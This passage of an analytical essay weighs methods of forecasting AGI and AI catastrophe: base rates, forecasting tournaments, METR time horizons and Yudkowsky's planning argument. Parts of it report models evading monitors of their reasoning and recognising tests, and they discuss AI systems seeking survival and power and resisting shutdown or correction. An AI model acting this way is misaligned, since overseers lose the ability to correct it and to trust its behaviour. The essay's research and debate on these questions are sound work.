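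One of his findings still holds despite these doubts: the failure to build AGI so far is weak evidence that it is a long way off. Someone who gave AGI a 1/300 chance of being built in the first year should, after 64 years of failure, give it a 1/364 chance in the next year, which is not much lower. So anyone who thinks AGI is very unlikely in the next few decades needs some other reason.

Davidson deliberately ignored all evidence about how close AI systems were to AGI because he wanted a starting point that people could adjust. He thought the evidence he left out would be the most important kind for some readers. His 8% is therefore not a forecast for someone who has seen what AI systems have learned to do since 2020.

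### Which cases are similar enough

Davidson's approach works only if the cases in a class are relevant to AGI. When Kokotajlo asked people to stop saying "outside view", Yudkowsky replied that they would just start calling everything "reference class forecasting". He proposed that the term should not apply when the new case differs from the cases in the class more than those cases differ from one another, because the forecaster is then only drawing an analogy. He argued that in the experiments where base rates worked well, the new case was another sample from the same bag, as when people used how late they had bought Christmas presents in previous years to predict how late they would buy them this year.

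Kokotajlo accepted the point and edited his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk. It now compares analogy to a reference class with lower standards, since the sample may be small and the similarities weak. One of his examples is a person who can't decide whether to think of AI as a technology or as a new intelligent species.

A base-rate forecast about AI depends on the reference class chosen. Humanity has survived every technology it has invented, so someone who classes AI as a technology will expect humanity to survive it. Another person might compare AI to the arrival of a more intelligent species and be less optimistic, because such arrivals have often been fatal to less intelligent species, as when humans reached new continents and many large mammals died out. They can keep answering each other's reference class with their own indefinitely, which Yudkowsky has called "reference class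 tennis".

By his standard, neither class is good enough. Railways and vaccines differ greatly, but neither can make plans, whereas an advanced AI system could. Mammoths did not design humans, whereas humans design AI. If AI differs from everything in both classes in such important ways, both arguments are analogies. They may still suggest ideas worth checking, but they should not be used to estimate a probability.

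One reader thought Yudkowsky had described a difference of degree, not kind. Even someone who forecasts this year's Christmas shopping from the last ten years has to decide that this year is similar and that ten is the right number of years to use. Like Hanson in 2005, the reader pointed out that other methods are open to bias too.

This reply has some force. People who refuse to use any reference class still end up with a credence. That may be fine if it comes from a well-tested model. Otherwise they are relying on intuition, with no way to tell when it has gone badly wrong, as the curriculum team's had. A forecaster can make reference classes harder to abuse by trying several and reporting all the answers. It is useful to know if the answers are close together, while answers as far apart as 1% and 40% show that base rates can't settle the question.

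### Whether extinction probabilities should guide policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the problem is too serious for governments to use such forecasts at all. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), an essay on their site AI as Normal Technology, they ask how a forecaster could justify to a sceptic a probability of human extinction from AI.

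A forecaster could estimate risk by counting past cases, as insurers do. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that an insurer's estimate of a driver's risk might vary by 20% depending on which past accidents the insurer counts, which is accurate enough to sell insurance. For extinction from AI, people have tried reference classes such as animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. We can't learn from any of these whether developers will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

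Another way is to calculate the probability from a theory, which works for asteroids. Nobody has observed an impact large enough to threaten humanity, but thousands of small impacts have shown how frequency depends on size, so astronomers can extrapolate to the large ones. Asteroid impacts are purely physical, whereas extinction from AI depends on technological progress and on how governments respond, and nobody has a comparable theory of either.

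That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, which other people might trust if the forecaster has a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a record can't show whether someone is good at judging very small probabilities. They imagine two forecasters who answer different sets of questions. Both always know the true probability, but one of them never gives an answer below 1%, so a risk of one in a million becomes one in a hundred. It would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another, to be 95% sure that the better forecaster got the better score.

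Telling two forecasters apart by their scores takes so many forecasts partly because they answer different questions, and luck in the questions hides the difference between them. Far fewer forecasts would be enough if both answered the same questions. But a person who makes a few hundred forecasts could still exaggerate tiny risks enormously without anyone being able to tell from the scores.

Narayanan and Kapoor think estimates of extinction risk are probably too high. People who expect AI to change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. One scoring rule also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0% about something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster is safer guessing high. They don't object to using these forecasts in academic research or private decisions. But they think a government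 that restricts what people may do with AI owes those people a better justification than a guess.

Some readers of the essay drew different conclusions. Hickman (2024), who works for the forecasting platform Metaculus, argued in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities for rare and unique events can be useful for policy. In a comment on the original essay at AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander asked whether unreliable forecasts should also keep people from being confident that restrictions on AI are unnecessary or would make matters worse. He didn't think this showed that governments should restrict AI.

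Englander is right that the essay's argument, if it succeeds, undermines an estimate of 0.1% as much as one of 10%. A government that does nothing is also acting on an assumption about the size of the risk. But Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a number carries no authority by itself. A minister who hears that the risk is 3% should ask how the forecaster arrived at that figure, and give it only as much weight as the method justifies.

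### The forecasting tournament

Their main example of how widely such estimates vary is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which they consider the best exercise of its kind. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, who are people with top records in scored forecasting tournaments. Participants made forecasts about threats to humanity, explained their reasons and tried to persuade one another.

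Narayanan and Kapoor report that the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%. A quarter of the AI experts put it at 12% or more, and another quarter at 0.25% or less. The median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, and only a quarter of superforecasters put it at 1% or more. Few people changed their minds during the tournament, even though it offered money for persuading others.

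By 2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. Four of those 38 were about AI benchmarks, and both groups had underestimated progress on all four. The table gives the probabilities each group assigned to the actual outcomes, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
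| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The Olympiad result alone favours the experts' view of AI progress over the superforecasters' by a likelihood ratio of 8.6 / 2.3, or about 3.7. Multiplying the ratios for all four outcomes gives about 65, but this greatly exaggerates the evidence. The same general advances in language models led to all four results, so anyone who underestimated those advances would probably have got all four questions wrong.

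The experts' advantage on AI may not come from a better understanding of it either. The tournament also asked about climate technology, where the experts again expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, but progress was slower than both groups expected. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the experts had expected 0.60 million and the superforecasters 0.32 million. Perhaps experts tend to be optimistic about technology in their own field, and optimistic forecasts happened to be right for AI. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

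Neither group's individual forecasters beat the simple methods of always predicting no change or continuing the current trend. Psychologists call this a comparison of clinical and statistical prediction, in which a person judges each case separately and a formula applies the same rule to all of them. The formulas did well here partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. Counting past cases works best for such questions, but the questions about AI benchmarks were of neither kind. The median of the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, but no more accurate than continuing the trend.

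### Eight weeks of argument

After the tournament, the institute wanted to know why people disagreed so much about AI. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, summarises the study that followed, "Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk". In April and May 2023, the study brought together 11 people who were sceptical about the risk and 11 who were concerned. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The concerned participants were all domain experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and other members of the effective altruism community had suggested them, so they don't represent AI experts in general.

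The participants read, debated and held video calls for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Over that time, the sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain why the estimates changed so little, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

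The sceptics and the concerned participants largely agreed that powerful AI would arrive. The researchers defined it as AI that outperforms people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The median sceptic gave it a 90% chance of existing by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave it 88%. The groups disagreed much more about what would happen next. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

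This disagreement came from something very like reference class tennis. The sceptics tended to start by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, which makes rapid human extinction unlikely. The concerned group started from what has happened to less intelligent species when more intelligent ones arrived. They were also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics thought were of little use for forecasting.

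One reader of the results suggested that the last difference might come from the positions being defended rather than from a general liking for such arguments. Someone who expects the future to resemble the past can point to the record, but someone who expects a break with the past has to explain why, usually in several steps. Another reader accepted this but thought it didn't help the concerned group, since long arguments about the future are usually wrong. This reader took the group's failure to persuade people with such good forecasting records as a strong sign that its argument wasn't good enough.

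How much weight the sceptics' forecasting records deserve depends on what those records cover. Superforecasters earn good records on questions that resolve within a few years and often have many precedents. If the sceptics had found a particular step in the concerned group's argument that failed, their conclusion would deserve a lot of weight whatever their records. If they mainly thought that arguments of this kind tend to be wrong, they were using a base rate too, and the concerned group could reasonably ask which past arguments it included.

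The researchers also asked both groups to find questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as replicating itself and avoiding shutdown. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups.

### Whether missed forecasts discredit low estimates of risk

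Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI progress. At the end of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public about a benchmark of hard programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI system to score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. The benchmark result is based on only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five, so it would be weak evidence without forecasters' earlier underestimates.

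The panel answered questions about longer-term progress in April and May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms very good professionals at nearly all useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation and costs at most five times as much to run as equivalent human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

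The same survey asked about METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task an AI system can complete at a given success rate. Task length is measured by the time a human expert needs. When the survey opened, the best system had a time horizon of 1.5 hours at an 80% success rate. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

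The superforecasters have raised their forecasts, though. They rated how much AI will affect society by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among those who answered in both 2025 and 2026, the average rose from 7.50 to 7.89. The experts' average rose about half as much, from 7.86 to 8.06.

People who were wrong about AI progress are not necessarily wrong about the danger, because a low estimate of the danger may not depend on expecting slow progress. The sceptics in the 2023 study gave powerful AI a 90% chance of arriving by 2100. If they became certain that it would, their estimate of catastrophe would rise only from 0.12% to about 0.13%.

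Fast progress matters more if it undermines the assumption that the world changes slowly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sceptic gives an 80% chance that AI will change the world slowly and a 20% chance that it will do so rapidly. The sceptic puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.05% in the slow case and 0.4% in the rapid case:

0.8 × 0.05% + 0.2 × 0.4% = 0.12%

Now suppose that the surprising benchmark results are four times as probable if change will be rapid. The odds of rapid change go from 1 to 4 to even, and the estimate becomes

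0.5 × 0.05% + 0.5 × 0.4% ≈ 0.23%

The sceptic's estimate has almost doubled but is still far below 20%. Even certainty that change will be rapid would raise it only to 0.4%. To go much higher, the sceptic would have to raise the 0.4% itself, which depends on what powerful AI systems will aim at and whether people could stop them. Benchmark scores are only weak evidence about either.

In a more direct test, the Forecasting Research Institute compared tournament participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of long-term risks and found correlations close to zero. Participants who forecast well in the short run were about as worried as the others. The comparison is imperfect for AI because the accuracy scores also covered subjects such as renewable energy and nuclear weapons. Within that limit, it counts equally against dismissing the superforecasters' low estimates because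 of their mistakes about benchmarks and against trusting those estimates because superforecasters have good records.

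## Trends without a known mechanism

Trend extrapolation, which did as well as the median forecast in the 2022 tournament, uses the order of past results, which a base rate ignores. Davidson's simplest calculation counts every year since 1956 as one failure, so shuffling the years would not change the answer. A forecaster who plots what the best AI systems could do each year can see how fast they are improving and estimate when they will reach a level that none has reached yet.

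A plot of a trend doesn't show why the points rise, so it doesn't show when they will stop. Gordon Moore, a cofounder of Intel, saw that the density of components on a chip was doubling about every year and predicted that it would keep doing so. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, this observation held up for more than 50 years, although the doubling later slowed to about every two years. The early points could not have shown how long the trend would last or that it would slow.

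Early data may not show whether growth will level off. For example, suppose two hypothetical curves start at 1 and at first roughly double every year, but one keeps doubling while the other levels off at 1,000. After five years they have reached 32 and 31, a difference that small measurement errors would hide. After ten years they have reached 1,024 and 506.

### Scaling laws

AI developers relied on one such regularity before anyone had a settled explanation of it. A language model first learns by predicting the next piece of a text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI reported that loss falls along a smooth curve as developers use larger networks, more text and more computation. People call such curves scaling laws. A simple version is

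loss = *E* + *k* / *C*^*α*

where *C* is the amount of computation. *E* is the loss that would remain however much computation developers used, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Developers estimate *E*, *k* and *α* from small training runs.

Suppose *E* is 1.7 and three runs reach losses of 2.70, 2.50 and 2.34, each using ten times the computation of the one before. The part of the loss above 1.7 falls by 20% each time, from 1.00 to 0.80 to 0.64. A fourth run, with ten times the computation of the third, should reach about 1.7 + 0.51 = 2.21. The company can calculate this before it pays for the run, without knowing why the fall is 20%.

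But the forecast is only about loss. A loss of 2.34 means that the network gives the correct next piece of text a probability of about 10%, on a geometric average, and a loss of 2.21 means about 11%. The extra percentage point might come from spelling rare names correctly or from solving equations, and the law doesn't show which. The law is even less informative about a network's aims. Two networks with the same loss could behave very differently after developers train them to act as assistants.

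### How METR measures time horizons

Forecasting AI abilities requires a measure that can be compared across years. The most influential one is METR's time horizon. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, calling the time horizon the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the task's length, which one can write as

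chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is how long the task takes a person, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is two hours and *b* is 1, the agent should succeed at 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% time horizon is then half an hour, a quarter of its 50% horizon.

The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent can work by itself. When agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people. METR also times people who are new to the task, so a two-hour task is one that would take a freelancer two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need far less time.

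The table gives some of the series. The first five rows come from version 1.1 of the measurements, which METR (2026) released in January. The last row comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
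| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

The last interval is so wide because METR was running out of hard tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in version 1.1 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those and used estimates for the rest. When a model passes nearly every task, there are too few failures to locate precisely where its success rate drops to 50%, so the estimate depends on a handful of long tasks and on the assumed shape of the curve beyond them. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with these tasks.

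Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of claims about language models, argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the alarm about Mythos was misplaced. He points out that the model reached the limit of the test tasks only at a 50% success rate, which is too low for anyone who needs reliable work. This is a good reason not to assume that a model with a 16-hour horizon can replace an engineer for two days, but it gives no reason to expect slower growth, since METR finds very similar trends at 50% and 80% success rates.

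### One more year at two speeds

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and that growth might have accelerated since 2024. With version 1.1, METR found a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024.

A forecaster who starts from 12 hours in February 2026 and looks one year ahead gets

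12 × 2^(365/89) ≈ 206 hours

with the shortest doubling time, and

12 × 2^(365/196) ≈ 44 hours

with the longest. The first is about five working weeks and the second about one. The inputs don't quite match, because METR corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026, after it had published the doubling times but before it arrived at the 12 hours. The correction lowered the values for recent models, so the true doubling times are probably a little longer. This makes much less difference than the choice between 89 days and 196.

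METR has since introduced much longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the new results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon is doubling about every 110 days.

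OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra about seven months after Claude Opus 4.6 came out. In that time, doubling every 89 days would turn 12 hours into 62, doubling every 131 days would turn it into 36, and doubling every 196 days would turn it into 25. A 40-hour week is closest to the 131-day forecast. But METR changed the tasks in between, and the starting value could have been anything from 5 to 66 hours, so this hardly rules out the other two rates.

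The doubling time seems more robust than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

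An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount moves the line up or down without changing its slope. If all the horizons were 2.3 times too long, then at 3.6 months per doubling the true line would be only about four months behind the published one. An error that grows with the length of the task would change the slope. One such error would arise if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, and ErnestScribbler couldn't test for it.

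### What the choice of period assumes

All three doubling times fit the same data, so a forecaster who chooses between them needs some idea of what changed. One possible cause is that developers have greatly increased their spending on reinforcement learning, in which an AI system attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. If that caused the faster growth, the pace should fall back once reinforcement learning takes up so much of the budget that developers can't keep multiplying that spending, and the longer doubling time will then be the better guide. If AI systems have begun to speed up the research that produces them, even a doubling time of 89 days may be too long.

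Some of the change may only reflect the choice of tasks. When METR moved to version 1.1, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, although the models had not changed. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

A forecast based on a proposed mechanism can also be less accurate than one that extends the trend. The alignment researcher Ryan Greenblatt had seen fairly good arguments that larger reinforcement learning runs would make progress in 2025 very fast, perhaps reaching a time horizon of eight hours by August. In August, METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours and 17 minutes. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) estimated that the horizon had doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically. Progress had sped up somewhat,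 but extending the earlier trend would still have given a closer forecast than eight hours.

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) suggests a mechanism, which is that agents often seem to struggle with stringing together long sequences of actions more than they lack the skills for single steps. In the simplest version, an agent has the same small chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task. It would then succeed about half the time at any task whose length equals its horizon, and would pass all six of six attempts at such a task in only about one of 2⁶ = 64 cases.

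METR's own data contradict the idea that failures are random slips. Among tasks 90 minutes to 3 hours long, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third, so something about the particular tasks must matter, such as whether they require a skill the model lacks. The trend fits the data equally well under either explanation, but what developers would have to fix to keep it going depends on which one is right.

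Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. If it is driving the trend, progress should be slower on work that only a person can judge, and METR's November tests fit that prediction. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results don't show how quickly models are improving at such work, so the gap could still close.

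### How much computation is enough

Some forecasters extrapolate an input to AI instead of an ability. The computation that developers can afford is easier to measure than a skill, but a forecaster then has to know how much of it is enough. Cotra's model of AI timelines, known as the biological anchors model, takes its candidate answers from biology, such as the computation that a human brain performs or that evolution used to produce one.

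Critics, including Yudkowsky, have objected that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that a figure for one is very weak evidence about the other, just as an aeroplane's fuel consumption can't be worked out from what a bird eats. A defender can answer that the model spreads probability over several anchors because no single one is reliable, and that a rough range is better than none.

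The choice of anchor matters because the candidates differ by very large factors. If affordable computation doubled every year, a threshold 1,000 times higher would make the forecast about ten years later, since 2¹⁰ is about 1,000. The model has more structure than a bare trend, but a good record of the growth in computation can support only the model's projection of that growth, not its threshold.

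### Whether AI will speed up AI research

Of the possible causes of faster progress, AI-assisted research would change the forecasts most, because it could feed on itself. In an invented example, developers need 12 months to produce a new generation of AI, and each generation makes research 30% faster. If every generation is equally hard to produce, the next ones take 9.2, 7.1 and 5.5 months, and the whole infinite series would be over in

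12 / (1 − 1/1.3) = 52 months

That can't literally happen, so at some point a shortage of chips or the time experiments take would have to slow progress. If each generation is also 30% harder to produce than the last, the gap stays at 12 months. If it is 40% harder, progress slows even though AI is helping more and more. Progress therefore speeds up only if help from AI grows faster than the difficulty of the research. The blogger thezvi notes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that small changes in acceleration can greatly change when things happen.

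The most detailed evidence comes from an 11-week investigation of Anthropic's internal data. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR found the company improving its AI about twice as fast in October 2026 as a year earlier, at least on tasks that are easy to measure. The true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR's best guess is that Anthropic's use of AI in research accounts for about 80% of the increase, which implies that without it the pace would have been about 1.2 times that of a year earlier.

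Outsiders can't check the 80%. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers. METR has seen this evidence, but everyone outside the two organisations has to rely on its testimony for that part of the finding.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's scores on its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training computation didn't cause this acceleration. It also warns that it may be overestimating the acceleration, because Anthropic's early growth was unusually slow and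 the index concentrates on tasks with checkable answers.

The technology writer Ramez Naam is more doubtful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argues that much of Anthropic's acceleration in the public record came from catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that greater spending and other inputs seem to explain much of it. This doesn't directly contradict METR, since a company can spend more on staff and experiments without increasing its training computation any faster, but it leaves less of the acceleration for AI assistance to explain.

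OpenAI's figures also suggest a smaller change. On an internal version of the same index, OpenAI measured progress of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, about 17% faster than Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024.

Employees report much larger gains. Anthropic's staff estimated that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Such answers are unreliable. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier risk report from the company and judged that a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its small sample and how the questions were framed. Counts of output have a similar problem. Anthropic calculated that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity.

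Even if the 12 were accurate, it would be compatible with research going only twice as fast. Suppose AI makes a share *f* of the work 12 times faster and leaves the rest as it was. The overall speed-up is

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f* / 12)

which equals 2 when *f* is about 0.55. If the other 45% of the work never got any faster, no improvement in AI could raise the overall speed-up above 1 / 0.45, or about 2.2. So a forecast of much faster research depends on AI taking over the parts that people still do. METR found no significant bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation, and it isn't confident in the result.

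### Benchmarks and real research tasks

Naam's main objection is that the famous curves describe tidy tasks, not the work that would have to speed up. Using Google's and OpenAI's own data, he estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real research tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The corresponding task lengths inferred from the Epoch index are 41 and 33 times longer. Epoch, the research group that publishes the index, has also found a gap. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including the two that lead the index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

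If the gap stayed at a factor of 33, the forecast dates would slip by about 18 months (five doublings at 3.6 months each), and the growth rate would stay the same. But Naam says the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon on real tasks grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. If he is right, the benchmark's doubling time doesn't apply to research.

The figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) look less discouraging. From March to October, agents' estimated completion rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate also varied with the type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. According to the company's specialists, people still came up with most of the key ideas behind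 its recent models.

Both sides have to allow for selection in the tasks. METR needs tasks that a computer can score, which favours the kind of work that training already rewards. OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to give the agents, and OpenAI warns that their requests may have changed as the agents improved. If they keep assigning harder work, the success rate could stay flat while ability rises. Giving every new model the same real tasks under the same conditions, and having experts grade the work without knowing which model did it, would do much to settle whether the gap is widening.

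### Capability trends and aims

All these curves measure how well AI systems perform tasks. The argument for catastrophe also depends on what the systems aim at, and the trends provide almost no evidence about that. Better training would improve a system's software skills whether it had the aims its developers intended or aimed only at its score. Time horizons would lengthen in both cases, so a doubling of the horizon has a likelihood ratio close to 1 between the two hypotheses. The doubling does affect how soon a system with the wrong aims could do serious harm, and how long researchers have to find out which kind they are building.

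Plotting models' aims from how often each new model misbehaves in tests is difficult because models increasingly recognise tests. According to OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra, which thezvi discusses in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. It also showed more signs of knowing that it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

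Thezvi takes the similar scores as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects the tests to become more misleading over time. The scores would look the same if the model's aims hadn't changed, or if they had got worse and the model had got better at hiding them.

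## Whether models of AI risk make predictions that could fail

Evidence can separate two theories only if they predict different observations. So anyone who argues from a mechanism should be able to name an observation that would count against it. Critics of the best-known argument for AI catastrophe have had trouble getting its supporters to name one.

### The argument from consequentialist planning

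In 2021 Yudkowsky debated the argument in writing with Richard Ngo, an AI researcher. Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on alignment research, summarised Yudkowsky's side in four steps, and Shah and Yudkowsky then went through the draft by email. The steps were roughly these:

1. Developers will very likely keep improving AI until they build AGI. Then either the world is destroyed, or someone first uses AI for a "pivotal act" that stops anybody else from destroying it.
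2. Both outcomes require plans that change the world on a huge scale. The simplest way to produce such plans is to forecast what might happen, weigh the consequences, look for obstacles and search for ways around them. Shah calls this "consequentialist" reasoning. A long list of shallow rules of thumb probably won't be enough.
3. Developers select systems that do impressive things, which eventually produces systems that reason like this. The selection doesn't determine what goals the plans serve, and most goals give a system reasons to survive and gain power, which would lead to human extinction.
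4. None of the methods people have suggested would prevent this.

Yudkowsky asked for several changes to Shah's draft. Shah had called this his "main argument", but Yudkowsky had tailored it to Ngo's questions, so Alignment Newsletter's *Disagreements between alignment "optimists" and "pessimists"* (2022) calls it his argument in that dialogue. Shah had also written that catastrophe would follow unless people found a way to constrain the goals. Yudkowsky preferred saying we should expect catastrophe "by default", because he didn't want to rule out other kinds of solution. Finally, Shah had described him as thinking it plausible but unlikely that limited AI systems could safely do alignment research for us. Yudkowsky rejected "plausible" because, in his view, work powerful enough to save the world is dangerous however a system does it.

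The words "by default" make the argument harder to refute. If someone builds a safe AGI, a supporter can say that its developers departed from the default, so the argument needs an independent description of the default.

### How the steps do on the three tests

Valentine tests a model by asking what else people would learn if a prediction failed, whether one part could change while the rest stayed true, and whether someone who forgot a part could work it out from the others. The four steps perform very differently on these tests.

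The claim that AGI leads to either destruction or a pivotal act is imprecise. Ngo doubted that every AGI could destroy the world, since humans have general intelligence too, and Shah expected people to coordinate to some extent to avoid the riskiest systems. If ten years passed after AGI arrived with neither outcome, the systems might have been too weak, governments might have restrained them, or the claim might have been wrong. The claim isn't specific enough to distinguish between these explanations.

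The claim about planning is much more tightly constrained. If a plan has to work despite obstacles that nobody listed in advance, whatever produces the plan must account for obstacles, and someone who forgot this could work it out again. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the example of a planner that has to send a laser beam across a room without fog scattering it. For the same reason, the planner has a motive to stop people from filling the room with fog, even though nobody gave it a desire to control people.

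Researchers could also show this claim to be false if they looked inside a system that had completed huge projects in unfamiliar conditions and found only a long list of shallow rules. But the claim doesn't specify how big the projects have to be. Shah expected rules of thumb to become less shallow gradually, and he thought Yudkowsky expected a sharper change. AI agents can now finish some tasks that take a person a week, which fits both views because neither specifies how long a task has to be before it requires real planning.

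In the claim about goals, having a long-term goal gives a system a clear reason to want to survive, since it can't pursue anything once people switch it off. But according to the argument, training could leave a system with almost any goal, so a person can replace one goal with another and keep the rest of the model.

Yudkowsky makes a more definite prediction about corrigibility, a system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. Developers can train a system on tasks where its mistakes are harmless and people can judge its work. He expects that when the system moves on to tasks where it could do enormous harm, its planning ability will carry over but its corrigibility won't. One reason is that his institute tried and failed to find a version of expected utility theory in which an AI would allow a shutdown without trying to cause one. (In expected utility theory, an agent weighs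 outcomes by how much it wants them and how likely they are.) Shah asked how the way the system was trained would lead corrigibility to fail. He saw no great reason to expect good behaviour either to carry over or to fail.

The theory does limit what to expect from some designs. Shah brought up cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI is unsure what people want and treats their behaviour as evidence about it. While unsure, such a system would ask questions and avoid irreversible actions. Shah and Yudkowsky agreed that it would eventually stop letting people shut it down. Shah thought it might have learned what people really want by then, but Yudkowsky thought nobody knew how to set it up to learn that.

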